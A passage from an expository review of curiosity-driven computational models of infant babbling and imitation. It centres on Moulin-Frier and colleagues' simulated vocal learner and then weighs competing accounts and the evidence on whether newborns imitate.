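Here x is the current value of a setting and m is its target. The damping ζ is 1.01, just enough to prevent overshoot, and ω₀ is 2π/0.8, or about 7.9 per second. With these values, a setting that starts at rest covers a little under 60 per cent of the distance to its first target before the second target replaces it, so its position in the second part depends on both targets. Similarly, in real speech, the mouth's position for one sound affects the next.

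The learner receives its own vocalisation as six numbers, which are the loudness and the first two formants (F1 and F2), each averaged over two windows, from 250 to 400 milliseconds and from 650 to 800 milliseconds. At any instant, loudness is either 0 or 1, and is 1 only if the pressure and voicing settings are both above zero and the tract is open. When there is no sound, the program sets both formants to zero.

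To analyse the results, Moulin-Frier and colleagues labelled each window by how much of it contained sound, though the learner has no access to these labels. A window was a vowel if sound filled more than 90 per cent of it, silence if sound filled less than 10 per cent, and a consonant if the figure was in between. Two windows with three possible labels give nine types of vocalisation, which they sorted into three classes. *No phonation* means both windows are labelled silence. *Unarticulated* vocalisations have exactly one window labelled silence, and *articulated* vocalisations have none.

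The classes differ in how much there is to learn. All silent vocalisations sound the same, so they occupy a single point among the possible sounds. An unarticulated vocalisation can vary in three of the six numbers, and an articulated one in all six. Moulin-Frier and colleagues expect a learner to need more practice where more numbers can vary, which they consider plausible but do not prove mathematically.

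### How the learner chooses a sound

The learner explores by goal babbling, and each goal is a set of six numbers describing a sound. It maintains two models, one for producing sounds and one for choosing goals.

The first is a sensorimotor model that covers the 18 command numbers and the six sound numbers together. It is a *Gaussian mixture*, which describes a cloud of data points as a sum of simpler, bell-shaped clouds, and this one uses 28. Given a goal, the program works out which commands have probably produced similar sounds and draws one of them at random. Early on, the learner has few examples and most of its attempts miss.

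The program scores each attempt by its *competence*:

c = exp(−‖s_g − s‖)

Here s_g is the sound the learner was aiming for, s is the sound it made, and ‖s_g − s‖ is the straight-line distance between them. An exact match scores 1, a miss by a distance of 1 scores 0.37, and a miss by 2 scores 0.14. Because the score is exponential, the same improvement raises it more near the target. Cutting a miss from 2 to 1.9 adds 0.014, while cutting one from 0.2 to 0.1 adds 0.086, six times as much. The measure therefore makes the learner favour goals it can almost reach.

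The second model estimates where competence is rising. The program fits another Gaussian mixture to the time, goal and competence of each of the learner's recent attempts. Within each bell-shaped cloud, it calculates the covariance between time and competence. If competence rises steadily, this covariance is proportional to the rate of improvement, so it measures progress as the difference between two averages did on the play mat. Clouds in which competence is falling get almost no weight. The learner then draws its next goal mostly from the clouds with the fastest improvement, which are its current progress niches.

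Each round of learning goes as follows:

1. The learner draws a goal from the interest model.
2. It uses the sensorimotor model to draw a command that should reach the goal.
3. It vocalises and hears the result, with a little noise added.
4. The program computes the competence of the attempt.
5. The program adds the command and its sound to the data for the sensorimotor model, and the goal and its competence to the data for the interest model.

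The program refits the sensorimotor model only once every 400 vocalisations. To get some initial data, the learner first makes a set of vocalisations close to its resting position. Most of these are silent, because pressure and voicing must both be above zero to produce sound, and both are −0.25 at rest. The learner draws its first goals from what it has just heard, so it begins by aiming mostly at silence.

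### Nine runs without other voices

Moulin-Frier and colleagues ran the learner nine times, for 240,000 vocalisations each, with no other voices to hear. The runs differed only in their random numbers. The researchers plotted the share of each class over time and identified stages by eye, placing a boundary wherever one fairly uniform period changed sharply to another. They acknowledge that another observer could have drawn the boundaries elsewhere. The table shows the number of runs in which each kind of sound was most prominent.

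| Stage | Runs that had this stage | Mostly silence and unarticulated sounds | Mostly unarticulated | Mostly articulated | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Second | 9 | 0 | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| Third | 7 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Fourth | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

Moulin-Frier and colleagues describe a global tendency to move from silence to unarticulated sounds and then to articulated ones. The first two stages support this claim, but the evidence from the later stages is weaker. Only four of the nine runs had an articulated third stage, so at most four followed the whole sequence. Two runs went back to silence and unarticulated sounds in their third stage, and all three runs with a fourth stage ended on unarticulated sounds.

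The researchers attribute some of this backsliding to forgetting. As the program updates its sensorimotor model with new data, it can lose what the learner knew about sounds it has stopped making, and the learner can then gain by exploring them again. They stopped the runs at 240,000 vocalisations to limit this effect, which was sensible, but it means the stage in which a run ended depended partly on when they stopped it.

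They describe in detail one of the clearest runs, which had three stages, with boundaries at about 30,000 and 150,000 vocalisations. The percentages below combine their figures for the nine types.

| Type of vocalisation | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent throughout | 45.3 | 4.0 | 1.6 |
| Unarticulated | 37.4 | 89.3 | 16.7 |
| Vowel, then vowel | 9.9 | 3.4 | 67.5 |
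| Consonant, then vowel | 6.6 | 0.5 | 6.5 |
| Other articulated | 0.9 | 2.7 | 7.6 |

In the first stage, the learner set itself goals with either silence or full sound in the first window, and silence in the second. It gradually raised the pressure and voicing settings of its first command, and so learned to produce voiced sound. In the second stage, most of its vocalisations were a vowel followed by silence. It learned to lower its jaw to raise F1, but the rest of its vocal tract stayed close to the resting position. After about 150,000 vocalisations, it made sound in both windows almost every time and used a wider range of vocal-tract shapes.

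The percentages for the second stage are hard to interpret, because the long run of unarticulated sounds reflects what the learner was unable to do as well as what it was trying to do. The learner was already choosing goals with various formants in the second window, but it rarely made any sound there because its voicing setting was still below zero and its vocal tract often ended up closed. This left the sensorimotor model with little data to improve with. Recordings of infants are hard to interpret for the same reason, since they don't capture which sounds the infants were trying to make.

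The amount of practice is at least conceivable for an infant. Long and colleagues cite an estimate that infants make about 3,500 protophones a day, or four to five per waking minute, from the first month of life. At that rate, an infant would make 240,000 in about ten weeks and more than 700,000 by seven months, when canonical babbling typically begins. The simulated learner needed fewer to reach its articulated stage, but its task was much simpler.

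### Long vowels more than syllables

The model matches infants least closely in its last stage. Moulin-Frier and colleagues describe this stage as babbling with articulated "proto-syllables", but in the detailed run, two-thirds of the sounds in this stage were pairs of vowels. Consonant-vowel sounds, the model's closest equivalent to "ba", made up 6.5 per cent, almost exactly their share in the first stage. Vowel-consonant sounds rose from 0.7 to 6.8 per cent. Even so, the main change between the second and third stages was that a sound that used to stop early now lasted to the end.

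The labels make a precise comparison difficult. A vowel pair can be a single steady vowel, although Moulin-Frier and colleagues say this is rare. A "consonant" can be a change in voicing or air pressure without any closing of the mouth. But the labels cover only the two windows, so a real consonant goes uncounted if the mouth closes briefly between them. Canonical babbling consists of well-timed sequences of syllables, and a learner that issues only two commands per vocalisation cannot produce a sequence like "bababa".

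The beginning of the sequence matches infant development poorly for a different reason. Newborns make speech-like sounds within days of birth, so they have no silent stage. Moulin-Frier and colleagues chose the resting settings to reflect that a vocal tract at rest makes no sound and that a speaker has to do something to produce a voice. This choice is reasonable, but it largely determines the first stage. The learner starts silent and draws its first goals from its own silence, so it is unsurprising that seven of the nine runs began with a mixture of silence and unarticulated sound.

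The order of the three classes also depends on how the program represents sound. The classes record only whether there was sound in neither window, one or both, so they do not capture how the anatomy of the vocal tract makes some vowels harder to produce than others. The program's builders chose to represent silence with no varying numbers, sound in one window with three, and sound in both with six. Moulin-Frier and colleagues write that a clear sequence certainly requires a system in which some vocalisations are harder to learn than others, and that this matters more to them than phonetic detail.

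The simulated vocal tract also does not grow. An infant's tract differs from an adult's in size and shape, and it changes while the infant is learning to use it. Moulin-Frier and colleagues propose a future experiment with a growing tract, in which a curious learner might return to the sounds that growth had affected most.

### What happens with random goals

The 2014 paper has no random-choice control, so it cannot show whether the order depends on curiosity. Three earlier papers by the same researchers made related comparisons, but only with vowels, so none of the learners had to discover how to switch on its voice.

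*Curiosity-driven phonetic learning* (Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer, 2012) comes closest to the comparison needed here. It tested three ways of exploring a simulated vocal tract controlled by seven settings. The first learner used motor babbling. The second chose a vowel at random as its goal, recalled the closest sound it had made, and tried small variations on the command that had produced it, keeping the best. The third did the same but favoured goals on which it was making competence progress. The second and third learners both made their first 100 vocalisations near the vocal tract's resting position.

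The motor babbler's sounds had the same distribution after 10,000 vocalisations as at the beginning. The curious learner's vowels started in a small cluster near the resting sound and gradually spread to cover the whole range. As they spread, its tongue moved from the front of the mouth towards the back, which Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer consider somewhat in line with observations that children tend to produce front vowels first.

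However, the learner with random goals also spread out gradually from the resting sound, and it used the tongue, lips and other articulators very similarly to the curious learner. The curious learner's advantage was that it ended up covering the range more evenly. Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer attribute the gradual spread to how the learner reaches for its goals, because a learner that tries small variations on what it already knows can only move outwards step by step. They compare this to maturation. In this experiment, most of the visible order came from goal babbling and local search, and it remained when they removed curiosity.

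They also say they did not compare the learners' final accuracy because the settings that gave the clearest differences in accuracy were not those that gave the most interesting developmental patterns. They chose very small variations to bring out those patterns. The gradual spread is a real property of the learner they built, but they adjusted that learner to make the spread visible.

Two papers from the following year have the opposite emphasis. *Exploration strategies in developmental robotics* (Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer, 2013) and its companion, *The role of intrinsic motivations in learning sensorimotor vocal mappings* (Moulin-Frier and Oudeyer, 2013), compare random and curious versions of both motor and goal exploration, with ten runs of each. They use the same synthesizer as in 2014 and measure how closely each learner could reproduce 30 test vowels. Goal babbling clearly did better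 than motor babbling, and curious goal babbling did somewhat better than random goal babbling, which wasted effort on sounds the vocal tract could not produce. Neither paper reports the order in which the learners took up different vowels. The first shows a developmental trajectory only for a simulated arm, without a random version for comparison.

The missing control, a learner with random goals, would have been easy to run, since in the 2013 version of the algorithm it differs from the curious learner only in drawing its goals from a uniform distribution. With the 2014 vocal tract, a random learner would probably still follow part of the sequence. It would start out silent, have to raise two settings before it heard anything, and find two sounding windows harder to control than one. But its goals should no longer be concentrated. The curious learner spent its first stage aiming at silence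 in the second window, whereas a random learner would aim at every kind of sound from the start. Comparing the learners' goals would therefore reveal more about curiosity than comparing their sounds.

A later study from the same group shows how much order can arise without any curiosity. Infants rely heavily on the jaw in early babbling and gain control of it before they gain control of the lips. In *Emergent Jaw Predominance in Vocal Development Through Stochastic Optimization*, Moulin-Frier, Brochard and colleagues (2017) gave a simulated vocal tract 40,000 random vowels to produce, one at a time. For each vowel, the program started from rest, tried random variations of its command, and shifted both the command and the size of the variations towards whatever worked best. The researchers recorded which of the seven articulatory settings the program began to vary most.

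The jaw accounted for almost half of the cases, and each of the other settings for between 4 and 13 per cent. Near the resting position, moving the jaw has a large effect on F1, and the program weighted errors in F1 three times as heavily as errors in F2, based on hearing research. Moulin-Frier and colleagues stress that the jaw's lead depends strongly on this weighting. They don't present the result as an alternative to curiosity, since a curious learner could choose the goals that they had set at random. But it means that an orderly use of the articulators is not, on its own, evidence that a learner is choosing its goals by learning progress.

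### Models that reward particular sounds

Other researchers have produced speech-like babbling with a different kind of motivation. *Elija*, a model that Ian Howard and Piers Messum described in 2011, gets an internal reward for sounds that are salient, varied and take little effort to articulate. Later, a caregiver's attention to its sounds also becomes a reward. By changing the balance of the internal reward, Howard and Messum got the model to discover several types of sound that correspond to the stages Oller described in infants.

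Moulin-Frier and colleagues object that Elija's designers determined its stages by setting the balance of the reward for each one. Their own 2014 learner keeps the same drive throughout, and its designers don't set when it moves to the next stage. This makes it more useful for explaining why stages occur at all. However, its stages correspond only loosely to infant sounds, while Elija matches them more closely because its designers aimed for particular infant sounds.

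Anne Warlaumont's models, from 2012 and 2013, come closer to explaining canonical babbling. In them, a network of simulated neurons controls a speech synthesizer. The neurons send each other brief pulses, as real neurons do. At first the network activates its muscles at random and produces mostly non-speech sounds. In one version, a human listener judges whether each sound is speech-like enough to reward. In another, a program rewards the sounds that stand out most, as measured by a model of hearing. Each reward makes the network more likely to repeat the movements that produced the sound. Moulin-Frier and colleagues report in the jaw study that both versions come to produce syllables.

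The second version needs neither a listener nor a measure of learning progress. Its reward counts as intrinsic motivation because the network gets it only for making the sound, but the reward is a fixed preference for salient sounds. Moulin-Frier and colleagues include Warlaumont's work among the models that fix the developmental sequence in advance, but that criticism fits Elija better. Although Warlaumont's reward favours syllables, directly or indirectly, the gradual change from non-speech to syllables results from learning. These models produce only that one change, so they do not address why vowel-like sounds should come before syllables.

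The two kinds of motivation should produce different behavior after a skill is mastered. A learner that seeks progress should lose interest in syllables once it can produce them reliably, unless it finds new ones to attempt. A learner with a fixed preference for salient sounds has no reason to stop making them. To tell the two motivations apart, researchers would need to track how often an infant makes one particular syllable before and after it becomes easy. A count of all canonical syllables would hide the difference, because an infant could be dropping "ba" while taking up "da".

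Some vocal structure may emerge without any reward. *Open challenges in understanding development and evolution of speech forms* (Oudeyer, 2015) describes an earlier model that did not reward progress, salience or successful communication. Random activity in linked neural maps made simulated individuals babble. The maps learned which movements went with which sounds, and neurons with little activity died off. Even an individual that heard only itself came to combine a limited set of sounds systematically.

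### What infants do when nobody answers

Infants vocalise a great deal when nobody is responding, which curiosity explains better than social reward does. Long and colleagues made all-day home recordings of 40 typically developing infants at about 7.5, 9.5 and 12 months. Coders listened to five-minute segments and judged how much of the vocalising was independent *vocal play* and how much was *turn taking* with an adult. Infants produced far more protophones (speech-like sounds) in play than in turn taking. Long and colleagues also cite laboratory work in which about 60 per cent of speech-like sounds were directed at nobody even while parents were trying to engage the infant, and about 80 per cent when parents were present but not trying.

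This is good evidence that infants do not need an audience to practise, but it does not show why they practise. A preference for salient sounds would also lead an infant to practise alone. *Timing of Intervals Between Utterances in Typically Developing Infants* reports that these self-initiated sounds tend to come in phrase-like clusters, which may allow a more direct test of the hypothesis. If infants babble towards goals, successive sounds in a cluster should sometimes look like repeated attempts at the same target, and the infant should abandon a target when its attempts stop getting closer.

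Long and colleagues propose that infants play with their voices because evolution gave them a specific pleasure in doing so. In their account, human ancestors had unusually helpless infants who depended on long care, and caregivers would have favoured those whose sounds showed that they were healthy. This is hard to reconcile with Oudeyer and Kaplan's preference for a single, general drive to learn. Other apes play with their hands, but Long and colleagues know of none that makes purely playful sounds. Oller, Ramsay and colleagues (2021), in *Protophones, the precursors to speech, dominate the human infant vocal landscape*, likewise describe speech-like sounds as common in human infants and rare, though not absent, in other apes. A general drive could still explain the difference if other apes had so little control over their voices that practice brought them no progress. The vocal models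 do not test this, because they give the learner a human vocal tract and nothing else to explore.

Deaf infants provide a more direct test of the models. In the 2014 simulation, a learner that could not hear would perceive every vocalisation as silence. It would make no competence progress at reaching any other sound, so it would have no reason to prefer vocalising to staying quiet. Yet according to studies that Long and colleagues cite, profoundly deaf infants make protophones in the first year at rates comparable to hearing infants, so progress in controlling sounds cannot be the only thing that keeps infants vocalising.

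Deaf infants might instead be learning how their vocalisations feel. The synthesizer that Moulin-Frier and colleagues used can compute touch and position in the vocal tract, but they gave the learner only the sounds. Giving a learner touch and position without sound would show whether competence progress could sustain vocal play without hearing, and how far that play would develop. Profoundly deaf infants usually begin canonical babbling months later than hearing infants. Hearing therefore seems to affect how soon infants produce well-formed syllables more than how much they vocalise. The delay is consistent with infants learning syllables by aiming at sounds, but it fits Elija and Warlaumont's models equally well, because those learners are also rewarded only if they or someone else can hear the sounds they make.

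The effect of company is the hardest finding for the solo model to explain. Long and colleagues calculated the proportion of syllables that were canonical in each five-minute segment. This proportion was higher in segments with some vocal play than in those with none, as expected under the curiosity account, but it was higher still in segments with turn taking. Infants practised mostly alone, but they produced their most speech-like sounds in exchanges with adults.

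Long and colleagues conclude that social interaction drives the most advanced sounds. The recordings can't establish the direction of cause, because adults may be more inclined to answer an infant who is already babbling in syllables, and their answers would make the episode count as turn taking. However, *Adult responses to infant prelinguistic vocalizations* cites other evidence that the presence of an engaged adult affects how much infants vocalise and how advanced their sounds are. This effect could fit with competence progress if a caregiver's reply made some sounds easier to learn or gave the infant a new effect to aim for. The nine solo runs had no caregiver, so they can't show whether a reply would do either.

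*Sensorimotor Exploration* (Acevedo-Valle, 2018) extended this line of work with a learner that could sense when its vocal tract had failed to reach a commanded position, and an instructor who responded to some of its sounds. When the learner produced something close to a useful speech sound, the instructor answered with a correct version, and the learner tried to copy it. Acevedo-Valle reports smaller errors, less repetitive exploration and clearer developmental transitions. If sensing the body's limits and having a responsive adult make the stages clearer, then curiosity alone cannot explain their order, even in a learner designed to be curious.

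## When imitation becomes worth trying

In the nine solo runs, the vocal learner heard only itself. Infants hear adults from birth, but their own sounds don't begin to reflect the surrounding language until around ten months. Moulin-Frier and colleagues suggest that infants take up imitation, like any other activity, when it starts to yield progress. An infant who can't yet keep its voice going gets no closer to "ba" by trying again, so it learns more from simpler sounds. Once it has mastered those, its attempts at adult speech start to improve, and imitation becomes a progress niche.

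Designers of earlier speech models built in the switch from babbling to imitation. In DIVA, the model that supplied the curious learner's vocal tract, the learner first babbles more or less at random and then, in a separate phase, hears speech sounds and learns to produce them. Moulin-Frier and colleagues wanted to see whether a curious learner would make the switch by itself, so they ran a second experiment in which the learner could hear an adult.

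### Choosing between its own goals and an adult's sounds

Before each vocalisation, the learner now chooses between two strategies. It can aim at a sound it selects itself, as before, or it can emulate the adult, in which case the program randomly picks one of the adult's sounds as the goal. The learner can't copy the adult's movements because it can't observe the adult's vocal tract.

The program now uses its interest model to choose a strategy as well as a goal, and it measures competence the same way for both strategies. The more progress a strategy has recently brought, the more likely the program is to choose it again.

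The first simulated adult, Teacher 1, had two sounds. Both were quiet in the first time window and voiced in the second, roughly like a consonant followed by a vowel. Early on, the learner does almost the reverse and rarely makes any sound in the second window.

The competence formula, c = exp(−distance), shows why emulation is unrewarding at this point. Suppose the adult's loudness in the second window is 1 and the learner's is 0. The learner is then at least 1 away from its goal, so its competence can't exceed 0.37. Now suppose practice reduces its error in the first window from 0.5 to 0.3. Its total distance from the adult's sound falls only from 1.12 to 1.04, and its competence rises by 0.025. If the learner had chosen a goal with a silent second window, the same improvement would have raised its competence by 0.134, more than five times as much.

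Moulin-Frier and colleagues measure time in updates of the sensorimotor model. Before about update 450, the learner made no progress by emulating and mainly pursued its own goals. Emulation then began to yield progress, and the learner used the two strategies about equally often. Between updates 450 and 800, it improved considerably and emulated more and more. Once it could reproduce the adult's sounds well, it made less progress by emulating and returned to its own goals more often.

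The paper's general description implies that the program updated the model every 400 vocalisations. If so, update 450 came after 180,000 vocalisations. In the solo run described earlier, the learner began regularly making sound in both windows after about 150,000. These are different runs, but the timing fits the explanation that the learner needed to control its voice throughout a vocalisation before emulation could be useful. Update 800 would come after 320,000 vocalisations, well beyond the 240,000 at which the researchers stopped the solo runs to limit forgetting, so some of the late changes in strategy could reflect forgetting and relearning.

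The researchers repeated the experiment with two other teachers, each with a different set of sounds. The learners' early sounds were very similar in all three cases, but their later sounds differed. For example, Teacher 3's sounds were close together in the range of possible sounds, and its learner explored a smaller area around them. Moulin-Frier and colleagues judged the similarity from plots, without a numerical measure, and they show only one learner per teacher. They also report that having articulated sounds to emulate made the learner produce such sounds more regularly than it had alone.

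The experiment had no control learner that chose between the two strategies at random. Such a learner's early sounds would still be much the same with any teacher, because it couldn't yet control the second half of a vocalisation. Its later sounds would still come to resemble the teacher's, because it would spend half its practice emulating them. The comparison of teachers would therefore probably look similar without curiosity. But the random learner would try to emulate half the time from the beginning, unlike the curious one.

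Recordings of infants would not reveal that difference. An infant whose babbling begins to resemble the local language at ten months may have only recently become interested in copying adults, which would support the hypothesis, or may have been trying for months without success, which would not.

The decline in emulation also depends on the teacher having only two sounds. Infants who hear a real language should lose interest in copying particular sounds, but not in copying generally.

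### An adult with the same voice

The simulation leaves out a difficulty that every infant faces. The simulated learner's vocal tract can produce the adult sounds exactly, but a real infant's vocal tract is much smaller than an adult's and has a different shape. When an infant and an adult make what we hear as the same vowel, the frequencies differ. An imitator therefore has to work out which of its own actions counts as the same as somebody else's, which researchers call the *correspondence problem*.

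A rough calculation shows the size of the difference. In a neutral position, the vocal tract behaves much like a tube that is closed at one end, and its lowest resonance is

F1 = v / 4L

where v is the speed of sound in warm air, about 350 metres per second, and L is the length of the tube. For an adult tract of 17 centimetres, F1 is about 515 hertz. For an infant tract of 8 centimetres, it is about 1,090 hertz. An infant that compared raw frequencies, as the simulated learner does, would judge its neutral vowel to be a bad copy of the adult's. If it then adjusted its mouth to bring the frequencies closer, it could end up with a different vowel.

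Moulin-Frier and colleagues acknowledge the problem but leave it outside their model. They note that most proposed solutions rely on adults, who respond to an infant's sound by repeating it or producing a better version. The infant then hears which adult sound goes with the movement it just made. On the play mat, the adult robot's lower-pitched imitations gave the learner this kind of information, but the learner did not use it.

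If infants do solve the problem this way, adults must imitate an infant before it can imitate them. The point at which imitation starts to yield progress would then depend on both how often adults have imitated the infant and how well the infant controls its voice. The simulation can't show this effect, because its adult never responds to the learner.

### Two accounts of why infants copy

Kaplan and Oudeyer applied the learning progress hypothesis to imitation before anyone built the vocal model. In *The progress drive hypothesis* (2007), they ask what drives infants and animals to imitate. They argue that the answer can't assume infants already distinguish themselves from other people, since early imitation may be one of the ways they learn to do so.

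In a later chapter, *From hardware and software to kernels and envelopes*, Kaplan and Oudeyer describe how a drive for progress could change what infants copy during the first year. They follow the psychologist Philippe Rochat in treating the repeated kicking and waving of the first two months as self-imitation, in which infants repeat their own movements. They suggest that infants start with their own bodies because the effects of their own movements are easier to learn to predict than other people's behaviour.

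After two months, infants have largely mastered these movements and pay more attention to people. Parents make themselves easier to predict by taking turns and copying what the infant does. An infant often continues an action when an adult copies it, which Piaget called *pseudo-imitation*. After five months, infants' attention shifts to objects. Kaplan and Oudeyer think the same drive could explain why infants take up a type of imitation at one age and abandon it later, though they don't claim it is the only one involved.

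They stop before the age at which infants clearly copy acts that are new to them. The vocal experiment suggests how the account would continue: infants would start to copy a new act once they have the skills to get closer to it with practice.

Triesch (2013) offers a different explanation in *Imitation learning based on an intrinsic motivation mechanism for efficient coding*. *Efficient coding* is the idea that the senses adapt to regularities in their usual input so that they can represent it compactly, much as a file compressor tuned to English text does better on English than on Finnish. Triesch proposes that infants find it rewarding when their senses can easily encode the results of their actions.

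The idea comes from work on vision. Zhao and colleagues built a two-eyed model that received a reward when it could accurately encode the images from both eyes. Two images of the same thing are easier to encode together than images of different things, so the model learned to point both eyes at the same spot. The method later worked on a real robot.

Triesch applies the principle to speech. As an infant listens to adults, its hearing adapts to their language. When the infant later babbles, it hears itself with the same adapted hearing. Sounds that resemble the language are easier to encode and bring a larger reward, so the infant makes more of them. Triesch presents this as a hypothesis, without a simulation or new data.

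Both accounts start from a drive within the infant, but one rewards improvement and the other rewards a good match, so they lead to different predictions about what infants copy and when. The entries below on new acts and mastered acts go partly beyond what the researchers wrote.

| What the infant copies | If progress is rewarding | If easy encoding is rewarding |
|---|---|---|
| Its own acts | Mainly in the first two months, until their effects become predictable | Only if its senses have adapted to its own behaviour more than to other people's |
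| Familiar acts | After two months, while interaction with adults still offers progress | Whenever the results resemble what it has learned from others |
| New acts | Once it has the skills to get closer with practice | Gradually, from the time it starts practising, if it already knows what the result should sound or look like |
| Acts it has mastered | Less and less | Still rewarding |

Self-imitation is a problem for Triesch's account. An infant that vocalised a lot before it had heard enough speech could adapt its hearing to its own voice and then be satisfied with the sounds it already made. Triesch suggests several ways to avoid this. The infant could listen for long enough before vocalising much, or its hearing could adapt less to its own sounds. But infants vocalise a great deal from the first month of life, so the first safeguard doesn't fit and the account needs another, such as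 the second.

Silence is another problem, because nothing is easier to encode. Triesch proposes measuring ease of encoding relative to how much information a sound contains, or adding a second drive, such as an interest in discovering new actions or a wish to communicate. The correspondence problem also applies, since there is no obvious reason why hearing adapted to adult voices would encode an infant's vowels easily. A learner seeking progress would become bored with silence, but it would still face the correspondence problem with adult vowels.

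The two accounts differ most clearly on when adult speech should begin to affect babbling. Triesch expects language-specific patterns to enter babbling early. If adults answer an infant's babble with similar-sounding words, later babbling should become more like those words, but unrelated words should not have this effect. The curious vocal learner, by contrast, initially ignored the adult. However, an infant with poor vocal control would show little adult influence under either account, so finding that the influence starts late isn't enough to decide between them.

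### The dispute over newborns

In 1977, Andrew Meltzoff and Keith Moore reported that infants two to three weeks old copied adults who stuck out their tongues, opened their mouths or moved their fingers. They later reported facial imitation in newborns, which would be hard to explain by learning because newborns have never seen their own faces. Meltzoff and Moore proposed that infants represent the sight and the feel of an action in a shared mental code, as *Imitation* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes.

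*Imitation in infancy* (Ray and Heyes, 2011) explains why many psychologists concluded that imitation must be innate. Infants a few hours old have had almost no opportunity to learn to imitate, and if they can copy a range of gestures, a couple of reflexes can't explain that range. If that conclusion is right, infants can imitate before they have any learning progress to guide them. Curiosity might still influence which acts they copy and when, but it couldn't explain where the ability comes from.

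Kaplan and Oudeyer allow for newborn imitation, "when it occurs". They suggest that if newborns can already match what they see to what they feel, copying people is the most predictable interaction available to them and therefore their first progress niche. This fits poorly with the rest of the hypothesis, in which a learner loses interest in whatever it can already predict. It also means that neither the presence nor the absence of newborn imitation would be evidence against their hypothesis.

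Oostenbroek, Suddendorf and colleagues (2016), in *Comprehensive Longitudinal Study Challenges the Existence of Neonatal Imitation in Humans*, recruited 106 infants for a much larger test at 1, 3, 6 and 9 weeks of age. At each visit, the infants saw or heard eleven demonstrations, each lasting a minute with pauses. Nine were human gestures (four facial expressions, two hand movements, and the sounds "mmm", "eee" and a click), and two used objects (a spoon that came out of a tube and a box that opened). After excluding sessions in which infants slept or cried, the researchers could analyze 64 infants across all ages.

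An infant who sticks out its tongue at an adult doing the same may be copying, or may do this whenever something interesting happens. To tell these apart, Oostenbroek and colleagues counted how often infants made each gesture during every demonstration. They then compared how often an infant made a gesture when the adult demonstrated it with how often the infant made it during the ten other demonstrations.

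None of the nine gestures passed this test, though tongue protrusion came closest. Infants stuck out their tongues more often when an adult did so than during seven of the other demonstrations, but not significantly more often than when the adult opened her mouth, looked happy or looked sad. When the researchers compared tongue protrusion only with mouth opening, as many earlier studies had, they found apparent imitation at 1 and 9 weeks, but they found none at any age when they compared it only with the happy face.

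This result seriously weakens the evidence that infants copy a range of gestures, but the test for imitation was strict. Infants had to make a gesture significantly more often when an adult modelled it than in each of ten comparison conditions, and a real effect could miss significance in one of them by chance. The tongue result still counts against imitation, because infants did not stick out their tongues significantly more often in response to that gesture than in response to three different facial expressions. It also counts against the idea that lively faces in general make infants stick out their tongues, since infants did not respond in the same way to an adult making sounds. Susan Jones has suggested that tongue movements are early exploration, and found that music also makes four-week-olds produce them.

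In *Re-examination of Oostenbroek et al. (2016)*, Meltzoff and colleagues reanalysed the data, concluded that the infants had imitated tongue protrusion after all, and criticised the experiment's design. A reply from the original researchers' side, *Individual differences in neonatal "imitation" fail to predict early social cognitive behaviour* (2020), calls the reanalysis statistically liberal. It also reports that infants' scores for newborn imitation did not predict their later social behaviour, although one would expect them to if this ability were the foundation of social understanding.

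A 2021 meta-analysis led by Jacqueline Davis, who also worked on the 2016 study, combined 336 results from newborn experiments and found a positive effect overall. But the results varied widely, and the variation was associated with the research group, not with any of the 13 features of method the team examined. Either some groups use an effective technique that nobody has identified, or choices made during testing and analysis produce the effect. It is still unclear whether newborns imitate tongue movements, but the evidence for a general ability to copy at birth is weak.

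### When infants start copying different acts

Heyes (2016), in *Imitation*, concludes from the Oostenbroek study that people learn to imitate. Oostenbroek and colleagues suggest that imitation may first appear around 6 to 8 months, close to the age Piaget proposed. Piaget thought that infants first copy sounds and visible movements they already make, and only later copy new acts. We would expect this order if infants copied whatever was just within their ability.

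Experiments with older infants suggest that the age at which infants start imitating depends on the act. In a 2007 study, Susan Jones had parents demonstrate eight simple behaviours to infants between 6 and 20 months old. The infants began copying different behaviours at different ages, many only in the second year. If imitation were a single ability that appeared at one age, then at about that age they should have started copying the acts they could already perform.

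Gradual learning explains these results better than a single inborn ability, but that learning need not involve curiosity. Triesch describes an older theory in which infants learn to copy through association. If a mother smiles whenever her baby smiles, the baby learns to link the sight of a smile with the movement of smiling. Infants would then start copying different acts at different ages simply because adults imitate some acts sooner or more often than others. Training by adults may matter a great deal. The encyclopedia cites a study in which chimpanzees raised by humans copied actions on objects as well as 18- to 30-month-old children, and better than chimpanzees raised by their mothers.

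Researchers could test for a progress drive in particular the same way as with babbled syllables, by checking whether infants copy an act less often once it is easy. Association doesn't predict this decline, and neither does Triesch's account, in which a good match stays rewarding. The decline would have to be specific to that act, because an infant might also copy less when tired or bored with the adult.

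### Giving infants easier sounds to copy

Moulin-Frier and colleagues predict that if infants begin to copy adults when copying yields progress, adults should be able to get them to start earlier by making easier sounds. To test this, they propose surrounding very young infants with simple sounds, such as growls, instead of ordinary speech. They would then check whether what the infants hear influences their own sounds earlier and interests them more.

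An earlier influence alone would be weak evidence for curiosity, because almost any imitator, including the coin-tossing learner, will succeed sooner with an easy sound than with a hard one. Greater interest would be more informative, especially if it appeared while infants were improving at a sound and faded after they had mastered it.

Two studies are relevant to the prediction, though neither was designed to test it. In the Oostenbroek experiment, infants heard "mmm" and "eee", which are much simpler than syllables, from the age of one week. They made "eee" no more often in response to "eee" than to anything else. They made "mmm" more often in response to "mmm" than to the opening box, but not significantly more often than in response to any of the other nine demonstrations. Simple sounds were therefore not enough to produce clear imitation in the first nine weeks. But each demonstration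 lasted only a minute, which gave infants little chance to practise, and the experiment included no syllables for comparison.

Patricia Kuhl and Andrew Meltzoff had more success with slightly older infants. In their 1996 study, infants aged 12, 16 and 20 weeks watched and listened to a woman repeating a single vowel, for a total of about 15 minutes over several days. The infants' sounds came to resemble the vowel they had heard. Infants' everyday sounds usually don't begin to reflect the surrounding language until at least five months later. The result therefore fits the prediction that simpler sounds influence infants earlier. It also suggests that infants can partly solve the correspondence problem for vowels by this age.

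However, the early influence would also fit Triesch's account, in which speech affects babbling from the start. A more decisive experiment would expose infants of several ages to growls, vowels and syllables for equal amounts of time, and record how long they listened and what sounds they made. If progress drives imitation, the sound that best holds an infant's attention should change from growls to vowels to syllables as the infant's vocal control improves.

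## From moving an arm to using a tool

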